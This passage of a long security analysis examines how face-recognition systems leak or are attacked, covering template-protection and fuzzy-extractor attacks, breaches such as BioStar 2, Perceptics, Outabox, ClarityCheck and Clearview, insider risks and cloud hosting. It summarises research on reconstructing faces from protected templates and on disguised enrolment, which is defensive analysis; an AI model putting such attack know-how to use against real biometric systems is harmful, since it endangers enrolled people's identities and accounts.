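In a common type of scheme, the token determines a set of random directions in the space of embeddings. For each direction, the system stores a single bit that records which side of it the embedding lies on:

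bit = 0 if (random direction · embedding) ≥ 0, otherwise 1

The bits preserve similarity in a predictable way:

share of bits that differ ≈ angle between the embeddings / 180°

If the embeddings of two photographs of one person have a cosine of 0.6, they are 53° apart, so about 30% of their bits differ. Strangers' embeddings are roughly at right angles, so about half of their bits differ. The system can tell the two cases apart without storing either embedding.

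An attacker can exploit the same property. In *Efficient Known-Sample Attack for Distance-Preserving Hashing Biometric Template Protection Schemes*, Lai, Jin and colleagues (2021) start with an embedding of the attacker's own face, change it at random many times, and keep the version whose bits come closest to the stolen ones. Against templates of 40 to 100 bits, each attempt took about two seconds, and the attack worked better on shorter templates. The attacker must know the random directions, which requires the token or something equivalent.

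This paper also settles what Wang and colleagues mean by "the token" in premise 6. They cite the paper by Lai and colleagues at this point, which is about protecting templates, so the token is part of template protection. It is not the key that lets a customer use an API, which programmers often call a token too. Jin and Tistarelli co-wrote both papers.

Wang and colleagues almost certainly use "token" to mean the secret behind a protected template. Lai and colleagues do not call the secret a token, but related work does. *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* (2017), which Jin and Lai co-wrote, describes replacing a leaked template by using a new "tokenized" seed. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) defines a per-user token as a salt, a secret key or a password.

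On that reading, premise 6 describes a serious weakness. If customers carry their tokens on a card or memorise them, someone who steals the database does not get the tokens, but face login was meant to save customers from carrying or remembering anything. If a supplier stores the tokens next to the templates, a single intruder or dishonest employee could take both.

Researchers therefore test what happens when the token leaks too, and the results are often bad. Atighehchi and colleagues attacked two schemes whose designers had estimated that a break-in would take 2⁴² operations for one and 2²⁵² for the other. With the token and one protected template, the attack took seconds. It still worked after the operator had cancelled the template and issued a new token. They tested it on fingerprints, but the designers had proposed the schemes for other biometrics too. In *Security Analysis on Locality-Sensitive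 Hashing-based Biometric Template Protection Schemes*, Paik, Kim and Seo found that many schemes of this family share one structure, so one line of attack can threaten many of them.

Han and colleagues tried their reconstruction on three newer schemes. These are averages over the same four judges:

| Protection | Reconstructed faces accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 83.1% |
| MLP-Hash | 66.2% |
| SlerpFace | 28.0% |
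| PolyProtect | 19.6% |

MLP-Hash looks weakest, but the gap between it and PolyProtect may come from how the researchers set up the secrets. They gave every MLP-Hash user the same secret, although its designers intended each user to have a different one, while every PolyProtect user had their own. For PolyProtect and SlerpFace, one lenient judge accounts for most of the successes, and none of the other three judges accepted more than 15.4% of the faces.

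### Fuzzy extractors when everything leaks

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute, practically impossible to reverse, and needs no secret key. A face system cannot simply hash its templates, because two photographs never produce exactly the same embedding, and the slightest difference changes the whole hash. Encryption avoids that problem, but the system needs the key at every login, so an intruder who takes everything gets the key too.

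A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that corrects small differences before hashing. Suppose an embedding were a single number, 23 at enrolment. The system rounds it to the nearest ten, 20, and stores the correction, −3, with a hash of 23. At login, a photograph gives 25. The system adds the correction to get 22, rounds that to 20, and subtracts the correction to recover 23, whose hash matches the stored one. A stranger's photograph gives 41, which becomes 38, then 40, then 43, and the hash does not match.

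The stored correction is the weak point, because a thief can use it to learn the number's last digit, though not whether the number was 23, 33 or 43. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and together their corrections can reveal a great deal about a face.

Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, tested how much. They assume that everything the system stores leaks at once, and that the attacker can query the protected model and knows which scheme it uses. Their attack, PIPE, trains an image generator on the corrections instead of on plain embeddings. They trained it on photographs of 9,177 people, with FaceNet as the recognition model, and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. Facial-FE is an existing fuzzy extractor, and E8 and Leech are two ways of rounding many numbers together:

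| What the system stores | Reconstructed faces accepted | Strangers accepted | Genuine users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain templates | 100% | 0.6% | 91.1% |
| Facial-FE, E8 | 99.6% | 11.2% | 92.9% |
| Facial-FE, Leech | 72.9% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| Facial-FE, Leech, randomised | 73.8% | 3.3% | 92.3% |
| Snapper-FE | 3.7% | 4.0% | 83.5% |

The randomised version had looked safe because three earlier attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time against it. PIPE first removes most of the randomness and then does as well as before, so resistance to earlier attacks does not show that such a scheme is safe.

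The researchers broke another design when they had two protected records of the same embedding. By combining them, they recovered the exact embedding for all 1,000 test images. This makes old copies more dangerous, because an operator that makes a new protected record from the same enrolled photograph after a leak, but keeps the old backup, would create such a pair.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose Snapper-FE as the remedy. It cuts the embedding into 21 blocks, rounds each one and stores only the hashes, with no corrections. It accepts a new face if at least four blocks match. PIPE did no better against it than a stranger would, and the reconstructed faces did not look like the victims.

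Snapper-FE rejects about one genuine user in six and accepts 4% of strangers, 400 times the rate that NIST allows. With a majority vote over several pictures, it accepts over 92% of genuine users and under 2% of strangers, which is still far too many strangers for a bank. A thief with the stored hashes and a way to compute embeddings could also test photographs of strangers in private, and at a rate of 4% would need about 25 on average to find one that works. Snapper-FE may therefore keep a customer's face private after a leak without keeping the account safe. The researchers leave the risk of impersonation to future work.

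They also assume the worst case, in which everything leaks. If an operator keeps the encryption key in separate hardware, an attacker may get the database without the key, and ordinary encryption would then protect the templates.

### The BioStar 2 exposure

The best-known exposed biometric database could be read without defeating any template protection. Suprema, a South Korean company, sells BioStar 2, a platform that organisations use to control doors with fingerprints or faces. In August 2019, researchers working with the review site vpnMentor reported finding a BioStar 2 database open on the internet and mostly unencrypted.

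They counted 27.8 million records, including the fingerprint data of more than a million people, face-recognition data, photographs of users, and unencrypted usernames and passwords. Many of the other records were logs of who had entered which building. Suprema later said that the incident affected far fewer people than press reports had suggested. The figure of one million covers only fingerprints, so it does not show how many faces were exposed.

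The case contradicts premise 2, which holds only if someone has set the access controls correctly. The data also came from many organisations, none of which could have prevented the exposure by securing its own servers.

The researchers reported that they could add users and change records as well as read them. An attacker who can do this can add their own face to an employee's record and walk in, without the model, a photograph of the victim or an adversarial example. Even a perfect liveness check would pass them, because they are a live person whose face matches the template. Wang and colleagues rank how hard it is to steal information from each component, but don't consider the possibility of altering it.

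### Why breach counts do not measure difficulty

Reports of stolen personal data are common, while reports of stolen face-recognition models are rare. It would be tempting to conclude that databases are easier to steal and that the ranking is upside down. But how often something appears in the news depends on more than how hard it is to steal:

known thefts = attempts × chance of success × chance that the public finds out

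The last factor is much higher for databases. Under EU law, an organisation that loses personal data generally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. US states have their own rules, which is why IDScan.net filed a notice in Illinois. No comparable general duty covers a stolen model. A company listed on a US stock exchange has to disclose a cyberattack that matters to its investors, which could include the theft of a valuable model. Many companies could still keep such a theft secret.

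Databases also attract more theft attempts than recognition models because personal data has far more buyers. A criminal can use a name, a birth date and a licence scan for fraud unrelated to face recognition. Selling stolen data also exposes the theft, as it did with IDScan.net.

An invented example shows how much these factors can distort the record. Suppose thieves try to steal 1,000 databases and 50 models. They succeed with 2% of the databases and 10% of the models, and the public hears of 90% of the database thefts but only 10% of the model thefts:

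databases: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 18 known thefts

models: 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 known thefts

In this example, a model is five times easier to steal than a database, yet databases account for 36 times as many known thefts. Breach reports can prove that databases leak and show how, but they cannot show which component is harder to steal.

### One chosen database or any of thousands

The record of breaches also mixes up two kinds of attacker. One wants the database of a particular bank, while the other will take whatever they can find. Suppose that 5,000 organisations keep face databases, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving its database open in a given year. The attacker who wants one particular database has a 0.1% chance of finding it open. For the attacker who will take any of them, the chance is

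1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The BioStar 2 and IDScan.net cases show that the second attacker can succeed, but they provide little evidence about the first. Wang and colleagues have the first attacker in mind when they discuss getting into a system's separate servers. That attacker may well find a well-guarded live store harder to reach than a model that the company shares with its contractors.

However, an attacker who wants one person's account does not always need the database of the organisation that runs it. *LBFTI* shows that a face reconstructed from one system's template can match other photographs of the same person under a different model. If a bank's customer has also enrolled at a gym, and the gym's templates leak, the attacker may be able to reconstruct a face from the gym's template and use it at the bank. They would need access to the gym's model and a way past the bank's liveness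 check, but not access to the bank's database. Each additional place a person enrols is another possible source of a leaked template.

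## Staff, contractors and outsourced developers

Staff and contractors may need access to parts of a face-recognition system for their work. Under premises 2 and 3, developers can see the model and the defence, and they may work for an outside contractor. Only system engineers and database administrators can see the enrolled data. If this division holds, a careless or dishonest contractor can leak the model but not the enrolled data.

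### Who needs access to what

| Role | What the work requires | What a dishonest person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Control of the servers and the database | Copy or change every record |
| Search operator, such as a police officer | Submitting a face and seeing the matches | Run searches for an outsider |
| Developer | Code, model files and test pictures | Copy the model, the defence and any real faces among the test pictures |
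| Maintenance contractor | Access to the equipment during a repair | Copy whatever the equipment stores |
| Enrolled user | Registering their own face | Register a misleading picture |

A subcontractor can fill any of the first four roles, but its contract is with another contractor. The organisation that owns the data may not have chosen the subcontractor, and may hear of a problem only through the contractor that hired it. API suppliers also have staff in these roles. An outsider who steals an insider's password gets that insider's access.

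The division between code and data is doubtful. Developers at a company that buys a finished recognition kit may never see how the model works. Developers also often need real faces, for instance to find out why a camera misses drivers at night.

### The border pilot and Perceptics

In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began testing whether cameras at the border crossing at Anzalduas, Texas, could photograph people in moving cars well enough to recognise them. The cars were travelling at under 20 miles an hour. CBP hired Unisys, a large technology contractor, to build the system, and Unisys hired Perceptics, a smaller company, to install and maintain Perceptics' cameras.

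*Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the inspector general of CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), traces the leak of the pictures to ordinary repair requests. Perceptics submitted tickets to CBP's help desk on at least three dates: 31 August 2018, 2 November 2018 and 31 January 2019. The approved jobs included replacing camera lenses and switching the cameras to monochrome.

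Perceptics staff did the repairs but also copied about 184,000 image files from the computer behind the cameras to an unencrypted USB hard drive. They took the drive to the company's office in Tennessee and uploaded the files to a server there. None of the tickets allowed this, and CBP did not know about it.

Unisys, the contractor that had hired Perceptics, investigated and concluded that Perceptics had wanted the pictures to improve performance. DHS OIG relied on documents and did not question either company, so the evidence for this motive is Unisys's own conclusion. The motive is plausible, though, because a company that makes cameras for moving cars has an obvious use for pictures of people in them.

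Sometime before 13 May 2019, a hacker attacked Perceptics' network with ransomware and demanded 20 bitcoin within 72 hours. Perceptics did not pay, and the hacker posted more than 9,000 files on the dark web. CBP estimated that the 184,000 files contained about 100,000 distinct images. It found 19 of these on the dark web, but the hacker may have kept or sold others.

The network also held 105,000 pictures of licence plates. CBP had let Perceptics have them during earlier projects, but the company had kept them longer than the one year allowed. The hacker also stole contracts, emails, system configurations, schematics and other technical documents about CBP's licence-plate readers.

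### What the stolen pictures were worth

The face pictures were much less useful to an impostor than a leaked collection of driving licences. The pictures had no names attached, and CBP had used them only to test the cameras, not to verify anyone's identity. An attacker could use one as a target image, but would first have to work out who was in it. CBP's privacy office rated the risk to travellers as low.

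The department's main biometric database, which holds records on more than 250 million people, was a far more valuable target, but DHS OIG describes no theft from it. The breach therefore does not contradict premise 2, which concerns the enrolment database itself. However, it shows that a contractor with no legitimate reason to access that database could still collect 100,000 face images from a roadside computer.

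### Why the rules did not stop the copying

CBP had prepared well on paper. Perceptics' employees had completed the required security and privacy courses, and those with network access had signed rules of behaviour. Unisys's contract with Perceptics included the data-protection clauses from CBP's contract with Unisys. CBP had also produced 56 privacy documents for the wider border programme.

But the computer had an open USB port, and the pictures on it were unencrypted. DHS OIG concluded that better technical controls could have prevented the copying. After the breach, CBP disabled the USB connections. About four months later, its staff said they had finished the software updates needed to encrypt similar equipment.

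The contract also required the companies to report a suspected incident within an hour of discovering it. Perceptics told Unisys, but Unisys did not immediately tell CBP, which learned of the breach from a news article about a week later. Contractors may well be slower to report a stolen model than stolen face images, because contracts seldom require them to report a stolen model.

The inspector general recommended that CBP carry out all the fixes its own security reviews had proposed, including USB restrictions and stronger encryption. It also recommended that CBP apply the added controls at every existing pilot site and routinely inspect equipment owned by outside companies. CBP agreed and said it had done the work, but in September 2020 the inspector general still listed all three recommendations as open. CBP's inspection plan, for instance, did not seem to cover the border programme specifically.

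CBP had also checked five other sites (four airports and a test laboratory). At three of them it examined the devices closely and found no stored traveller biometrics. One of its reviews recommended asking Unisys for evidence that devices were not storing images, and later examining the hard drives to verify this. Examining the drives matters more, because a contractor that copies pictures without permission may also deny having them.

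### Outabox and the unpaid developers

Perceptics took the pictures for its own use and then lost them. In a 2024 Australian case, the people who built a system may have deliberately exposed its data.

Outabox supplied sign-in and licence-scanning systems to clubs in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. In the spring of 2024, an anonymous website appeared with a tool for searching what it said were the records of more than a million patrons. The people behind it said they were developers in the Philippines and that Outabox had not paid them for 18 months, according to Biometric Update's *Reported Australian biometric data breach prompts arrest and hysteria*. Cyber Daily's *ClubsNSW, OutABox data breach not a hack, NSW Police makes arrest* (2024) and Information Age's *Man arrested over ClubsNSW data breach* give the responses of the police, the company and ClubsNSW, the clubs'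 industry body:

| | What the website claimed | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Offshore developers whom Outabox had hired | Police called it a problem with a third-party provider, not a hack |
| Scale | More than a million people at 19 venues | ClubsNSW said fewer than 20 clubs used the provider; police also spoke of a million names |
| Contents | Face-recognition biometrics, licence scans, signatures, addresses, birth dates and gambling records | Police confirmed only personal information of patrons who had signed in with a driving licence |
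| The company's conduct | Outabox had not paid for the work | Outabox said the site contained false statements meant to harm it |

The police may have taken their figure of a million from the website. The NSW Government's official notice, *Outabox data breach*, says only that patrons' personal information "may have been compromised".

On 2 May 2024, police arrested a 46-year-old man at a house in Sydney and later charged him with blackmail, which Costin reports carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The man received bail and was due in court on 12 June. The reports from that month mention a charge but no conviction. The website then changed its account to say that nobody had hacked anything and no private data had become public, but that statement soon disappeared too.

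The arrest makes the story about the Philippine developers less certain. Biometric Update mentions a suggestion in the Australian press that the website's Philippine registration was a ruse. But police regard this as a provider problem, which still suggests someone with access through Outabox or a company working for it. If the website's account is true, outsourced developers held identity documents and photographs of faces, which premise 3 does not allow for.

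### Whether the faces were biometric data

Troy Hunt, who runs a service that tells people when their data has leaked, doubted the claim about biometrics, writing in *Weekly Update 398* that the facial recognition "probably isn't actual biometrics". The website appeared to describe face images that had not been converted into templates, and an article in Biometric Update similarly argues that such images are not directly useful for biometric comparison.

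The distinction between an image and a template is correct, but the absence of templates does little to protect the patrons. Anyone can compute an embedding from a clear photograph with a public model, and an impostor who has a photograph doesn't need template inversion. According to the article, template inversion is possible in theory but has not yet been seen in real crimes. If that is right, criminals have even more reason to prefer photographs.

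It is still uncertain how many face photographs the Outabox data contained and whether the clubs had used them for enrolment. If they had, the leak included enrolled images. If the images were only sign-in pictures and licence scans, an attacker could still use them as target images, with names and addresses attached.

### The checkpoint vendor at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks travellers with machines that scan a passport or driving licence and compare its photograph with a live picture of the traveller's face. According to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), officials have said that the systems do not automatically store data and that the photographs are deleted after a match, but TSA can switch on logging for tests.

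In September 2026, the inspector general who had investigated the border pilot published a summary of an audit of these machines. Its main finding about data was that the vendor could access and extract images of passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge, according to *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* (Kimery, 2026). The summary calls this kind of problem a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' privacy, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026).

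Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), an article on a small, openly critical blog, describes the finding in more detail. The vendor could take the images while fixing faults or improving the software. TSA had no policy for this, no log of when data left the system and no way to confirm that the vendor had deleted its copies. The routine deletion of passengers' data worked properly.

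The official assurance and the audit can therefore both be right. The assurance covers what happens to a picture when a traveller walks through the checkpoint, but the vendor accessed the data during repairs and upgrades. Deleting pictures at the checkpoint does not delete copies that were already taken.

The audit establishes that the vendor was able to take images, but not that it took any or misused them. Bureaucracy Times writes as if the vendor did take some. It mentions passengers whose documents the vendor "pulled", but gives no number of images. Its description of the vendor as "quietly copying passport images" goes further than the finding it reports. None of these accounts describes a sale, a leak or an impersonation that used the pictures, but without a log TSA would find it hard to rule these out.

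These images would be more useful to an impostor than the ones Perceptics took. Like the licence scans from IDScan.net, they pair a face with a name, and the machine compares that same photograph with the live traveller.

TSA accepted all three recommendations about the vendor, but one remained open and unresolved, Bureaucracy Times reports. The auditors also secretly tested how well checkpoints catch false documents, but details of the results are classified. The public summary therefore gives much more information about how the data could leak than about whether an impostor could get through.

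### Staff who sell searches

A search operator can use the system to find out who a face belongs to, or where cameras have recorded it, and pass on the answer. The operator can do this without a copy of the database, and even without the ability to export one.

In 2020, Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the Russian digital-rights group Roskomsvoboda, paid a seller 16,000 roubles (then about $200) for a search of Moscow's camera system. She supplied photographs of herself and received a list of places where the cameras had recorded a similar face. The seller must have had access to the system or known someone who did.

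The buyer of such a search learns nothing about the model, the defence or the threshold, but a stalker hardly needs that information. The search's value for impersonation depends on the system. A search of a bank's or employer's records could show an attacker which people in a set of photographs are enrolled, without the attacker having to steal the database.

Search access is also harder to restrict than database access, because many more people need it. Suppose that everyone with access has an independent 0.1% chance of selling it in a given year. With three administrators, the chance that at least one does so is

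1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.003

With 1,000 police officers who can run searches, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The 0.1% figure is invented, and a corrupt administrator could do far more damage than a corrupt officer. But thousands of people may be able to query a database that very few can copy.

### An insider who enrols a misleading face

The least privileged insider is an ordinary user. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines a scenario in which a student or employee enrols while wearing a specially designed disguise. The system stores a template that reflects both the face and the disguise, and other people who wear the same disguise may later pass as the person who enrolled.

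Chen and colleagues tested the idea on six recognition models, five commercial services and three physical devices. It worked every time in some settings, including on devices with liveness checks. Those are the best results, so they do not describe the average system. The researchers reported the problem to the affected vendors and proposed a first defence.

This attack does not fit the ranking well because the insider steals nothing and needs no access to the company's model, its code or other people's records. They only add a misleading record to the database, which anyone who enrols can do. In the earlier BioStar 2 exposure, outsiders could change records because the database was open, whereas here the system accepts the misleading record as part of normal enrolment.

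The attack also works only on the account of the insider who cooperated, so the attacker cannot use it to empty a stranger's bank account. It is still a serious threat to a locked building, where any employee's account opens the door. The record includes the insider's name, so an investigator would know whom to question first.

A wrong match might not attract attention quickly, though. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 80 volunteers, 73 of whom had used face recognition. About 48% of those users said a system had mistaken them for someone else, and 81% said one had failed to recognise them. These figures are the shares of users who remembered ever having seen an error, not error rates, but they suggest that many users would assume a strange result was an ordinary mistake.

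### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is right that contractors see technical material. The hacker who broke into Perceptics found configurations and schematics, but they were for licence-plate readers, not a recognition model. None of the cases involves a developer who stole a face-recognition model, but this is only weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, because companies can keep them quiet.

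Contractors can see real faces as well as code. Perceptics copied faces, the TSA vendor could have done so, and Outabox's developers may have. Perceptics and the TSA vendor were able to because they had access to equipment that held real pictures, and repairing or improving a recognition system gives people a reason to look at them.

Premise 2 holds up better because it concerns the enrolment database on the production server. Perceptics took pictures from a test, and the TSA vendor could reach scanned documents, but neither case involved a central store of templates. Premise 2 still assumes that an organisation keeps control of its administrator accounts, which is not always true. Wilkinson's *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (2026) reports weaknesses that could let an attacker compromise networks and access sensitive information.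 Kimery's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* (2026) also describes serious weaknesses in the TSA's control over access to such information.

So the enrolment database may belong at the top of Wang and colleagues' ranking while the faces of enrolled people do not. The draft European scheme for grading attacks similarly distinguishes closely guarded information from information that subcontractors receive. CBP presumably considered its pictures closely guarded, yet a subcontractor's repair staff could carry them away.

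### Controls that would have helped

Each case had a fairly simple weak point, and none of the controls below requires a better recognition model:

| Case | Control most likely to have stopped it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CBP and Perceptics | Blocking USB storage and not keeping pictures on roadside equipment | A contractor could copy pictures from the server that receives them |
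| Outabox, if developers were the source | Giving developers test data from consenting volunteers instead of patrons' records | Staff who run the live service could still leak it |
| TSA's vendor | Allowing access only for an approved repair, with a log of every file | Someone could photograph the screen |
| Sold searches | Requiring a case number and a second person's approval | Two officers could work together |
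| Misleading enrolment | Taking the picture under supervision, with the face uncovered | The supervisor could be dishonest |

Encryption would have given CBP only limited protection. It protects a hard drive that someone removes or steals, but a technician working on a running computer may be able to open the pictures just as the software does. Encryption protects the pictures from maintenance staff only if the key is unavailable during repairs. Keeping no pictures on the device avoids the problem, provided that someone checks that none are stored there, as CBP later did at three sites.

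Test images from volunteers cost money and never quite match real conditions. Apple could collect them for Face ID, but a small company that serves a few dozen clubs could not afford to do so on Apple's scale. It could still limit developers to a small set of real pictures, keep those pictures on its own machines, and close the developers' accounts when a contract ends or a payment dispute begins.

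Approval rules are cheap for repairs, which are rare, and more expensive for police searches, which may be urgent. A police force could let officers search at once and have someone review a random sample the next day. If reviewers check 5% of searches and always recognise an improper one, an officer who sells 20 searches has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

chance of being caught. Real reviewers would miss some, since a corrupt officer can attach a genuine case number to a search that has nothing to do with it.

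## Systems hosted in the cloud

An organisation that rents its servers puts one more outside company close to its data. Under premise 6, that company may have "full knowledge of the specific modules". Wang and colleagues name Google Cloud Platform as an example of such a host, but they offer no evidence about what a host's staff can see.

Suppose that a bank runs its own recognition model, defence and enrolment database on rented machines.

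### Who can reach what

The host and the customer divide the work of securing a cloud-hosted system. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that lets several customers share one physical machine. The customer looks after the operating system it installs, its own programs and the firewall settings. The division depends on which services the customer uses.

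Four groups might reach the bank's data:

| Who | What they might reach | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The host's staff | Anything on the rented machines, unless the host's design prevents it | The host's hardware, software and contract |
| The bank's administrators | The model, the defence and the database | Permissions that the bank sets |
| Anyone with a valid password or key | Whatever that password or key opens | Its permissions, and how soon the bank cancels it |
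| The public | Whatever the bank leaves open | The bank's storage settings |

The host is responsible mainly for limiting its own staff's access. Many organisations don't realise this and expect the host to keep their data safe, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*.

### What the host's staff can see

"Full knowledge" could mean that the host's staff can read the data, that the contract allows them to, or that they have read it.

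AWS says nobody can log in to the physical machines that use Nitro, the system behind its rented computers, or read a customer's memory or encrypted disks. Maintenance staff must use a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Protecting memory matters because a running recognition system normally keeps its model weights there in readable form, along with the templates it is comparing. AWS has promoted Nitro specifically as a way to protect model weights, according to AWSInsider (2024).

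AWS also makes this promise in its contract. Its service terms, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, state that staff have no technical means to read or copy content on Nitro machines or on encrypted disks attached to them. The promise does not cover unencrypted disks.

AWS promises less for its services in general. It says that it designs all its systems to prevent staff from accessing customer data for "unauthorized purposes", which does not rule out authorised access. It gives examples of services that allow staff no access at all, including its key-management service, but S3, its widely used file storage, is not among them. A bank that keeps its templates on an encrypted disk but its enrolled images in S3 may therefore have a stronger promise for the templates than for the images.

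It is harder to establish what staff do in practice. AWS reports that NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed Nitro in 2023 and found no design gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. However, NCC Group's summary lists the Nitro hypervisor, the software that keeps customers apart, among the things the firm did not evaluate. The review therefore supports the claim that AWS designed no way in for its staff, but does not show that the software is free of mistakes. AWS (2026) lists a newer technical paper, open for public review, on how it isolates customers.

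None of the breaches described so far is known to have involved a cloud host's employee. This is weak evidence that such employees never misuse their access, because one who looked at a few records and sold nothing might never be caught.

AWS probably does not have "full knowledge" of a system run by a bank that uses Nitro machines and encrypts its disks. AWS knows who the customer is, which machines it rents and how much data it stores, but says its own staff cannot read the model, the templates or the token. AWS's promises do not cover Google or a small local host, whose staff may well be able to log in to every machine. Premise 6 may therefore hold for only some hosts, so a customer has to check the terms and design of the one it uses.

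### The ClarityCheck exposure

In August 2026, news outlets reported that ClarityCheck had left face images open to the public in Amazon's cloud. ClarityCheck is a people-search service whose users can upload a photograph to find out who is in it.

Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher known for finding unprotected databases, discovered the images. Information Security Buzz reports that he counted 9,042,977 files totaling 450.2 GB, stored without a password or encryption. Most were in folders named "faces" and "profiles". The files average about 50 KB, which is small for a photograph but large enough to hold a clear face. 9to5Mac's *ClarityCheck people-finder left millions of face photos exposed, likely without their knowledge* notes that the collection included cropped and resized copies of the same pictures. It therefore probably showed far fewer than nine million people.

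Fowler found the storage address in the code of ClarityCheck's public website. The company disputes that the images were "publicly exposed", because search engines did not list the address and an ordinary visitor would not have come across it. This defence is weak because only the secrecy of the address protected the files, and the company had put the address in code that visitors' browsers download.

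Nobody outside the company knows how long the storage was open. Slashdot's *Reverse-Lookup Service Exposed Millions of Photos of People's Faces* quotes a WIRED report that it was "seemingly exposed for months". The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* reports that Fowler could not tell whether anyone else had downloaded the files, because the storage had no access logs he could review.

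Accounts of the company's response also differ. TechRadar reports that ClarityCheck responded quickly to Fowler, closed the storage and thanked him. But Arntz (2026) writes in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that Fowler's earlier alerts had no effect and that the company restricted access only after WIRED contacted it in July. WIRED's version is probably more reliable on the order of events, because its reporters took part in them. The company said it acted immediately once the "appropriate teams" knew, so both accounts could be partly true if Fowler's first messages went to the wrong people.

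ClarityCheck states in its terms that it deletes uploaded images after 14 days, but Fowler found older ones. If the company had followed this limit, a visitor could have seen at most two weeks of uploads at any time.

The collection does not seem to have been an enrolment database, although TechRadar's headline calls the files "facial recognition images". Arntz reports that ClarityCheck says it does not use facial recognition, and Fowler thought that users had uploaded the pictures for searches or identity checks. An impostor could use them as target images, mostly of people who may never have used the service. A separate fault on ClarityCheck's website let anyone enter a name and get possible addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The Next Web notes that the reports did not connect those details to the photographs.

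The case does not support premise 6, because the exposure did not depend on anything the host's staff could see. Fowler could not determine whether ClarityCheck or a contractor managed the storage. Either way, under AWS's division of responsibility, the customer is responsible for choosing who may open the files.

### One key that opens several components

Under premise 1, an attacker would probably need separate access to the server that holds each component. In the cloud, access depends more on who has the credentials, the passwords and keys that prove to the host that a request comes from the customer. A program usually identifies itself with a secret string, such as an API key, and anyone who copies the string can make the same requests. The host may not notice that someone else is making them, and it often cannot ask for a second proof, such as a code from a phone, because no person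 is present to provide it.

Developers sometimes write these keys into a program's code for convenience. Anyone who can read the code can then use the keys, including contractors and people who find an old copy. If a key is inside a phone app, every customer has it. This weakens the distinction between premises 2 and 3, because a developer who finds the database's key in the code can also open the database.

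In 2020, an exposure at Clearview AI showed how far one mistake can reach. The company sells police a search tool built on billions of photographs from the web. Mossab Hussein of the security firm SpiderSilk found that the server holding its source code asked for a password but let anyone register as a new user. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* describes what was inside:

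| What the server held | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Source code | Information about how the company's software worked |
| Keys to cloud storage | Finished and unreleased apps, and about 70,000 videos from a camera in the lobby of a residential building |
| Tokens for Slack, a messaging service | The company's private messages |

The apps and videos were in separate storage with its own access control, but this did not protect them because the keys were stored with the code.

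Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that the flaw exposed no biometric identifiers, search history or personally identifiable information. That is hard to reconcile with the exposure of thousands of videos of residents, though Ton-That said the building's management had given permission for them. The company also said it had changed the keys and that an audit had found no other unauthorised access. ITPro's *Clearview AI source code exposed in major security lapse* describes the code as belonging to Clearview's entire face-recognition database, but that does not mean the data in it was exposed. None of the accounts reports that the model weights or the billions of photographs were exposed.

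It was Clearview's second security failure in about two months. In February a hacker had stolen its client list, according to SC Media's *Clearview AI source code, facial recognition apps, data exposed*.

An invented example shows how much a shared key can matter. Suppose that the model, the defence and the database are on three servers, and that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each one. The chance of getting all three is

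0.05³ = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. If one administrator's key opens all three servers and has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance is one in 20. Separate servers therefore help much less if they share a key. A bank can give each program a key that opens only what the program needs, but somebody usually still has an account that can change all the permissions.

Leaked passwords are plentiful. ExpressVPN reports that in late 2025 Fowler found a collection of 149 million logins and passwords. These included logins for financial services, Facebook and dating sites, so the total does not measure how many would open a company's cloud account, or how often developers leave keys in code.

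### Keys that the customer controls

A customer can encrypt its stored data with a key it controls. This would protect the nightly backup in the earlier example, as long as the thirty people who could open the backup could not also use the key.

Encrypting the database helps much less against an attacker who takes over the running system, because the system needs the key at every login. The customer may keep the key in the host's key-management service or on its own premises, but either way the recognition program needs permission to use it. If a credential in the program's code grants that permission, someone who steals the code may be able to decrypt the database.

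A customer that keeps the key on its own premises can cut off the host by refusing to supply the key. But if the customer's key server fails, face logins may stop working.

Encryption would not necessarily have protected ClarityCheck's images either. Some storage systems automatically decrypt a file for anyone who has permission to read it, so if the customer has given that permission to the public, strangers receive the readable file. Encryption prevents this only if the reader also needs permission to use the key.

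### Hardware that shields data in use

Shielded hardware is meant to protect data while a program uses it. AWS sells this protection under names such as Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is a part of a rented machine that runs a program out of reach of the rest of the machine.

The shield can also keep out the customer's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests this for highly sensitive data. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of the software that is running. A face-login system could use it like this:

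1. The bank prepares a fixed version of its recognition software and records its digital fingerprint.
2. The rented machine starts the software, and the hardware signs a statement of the fingerprint it finds.
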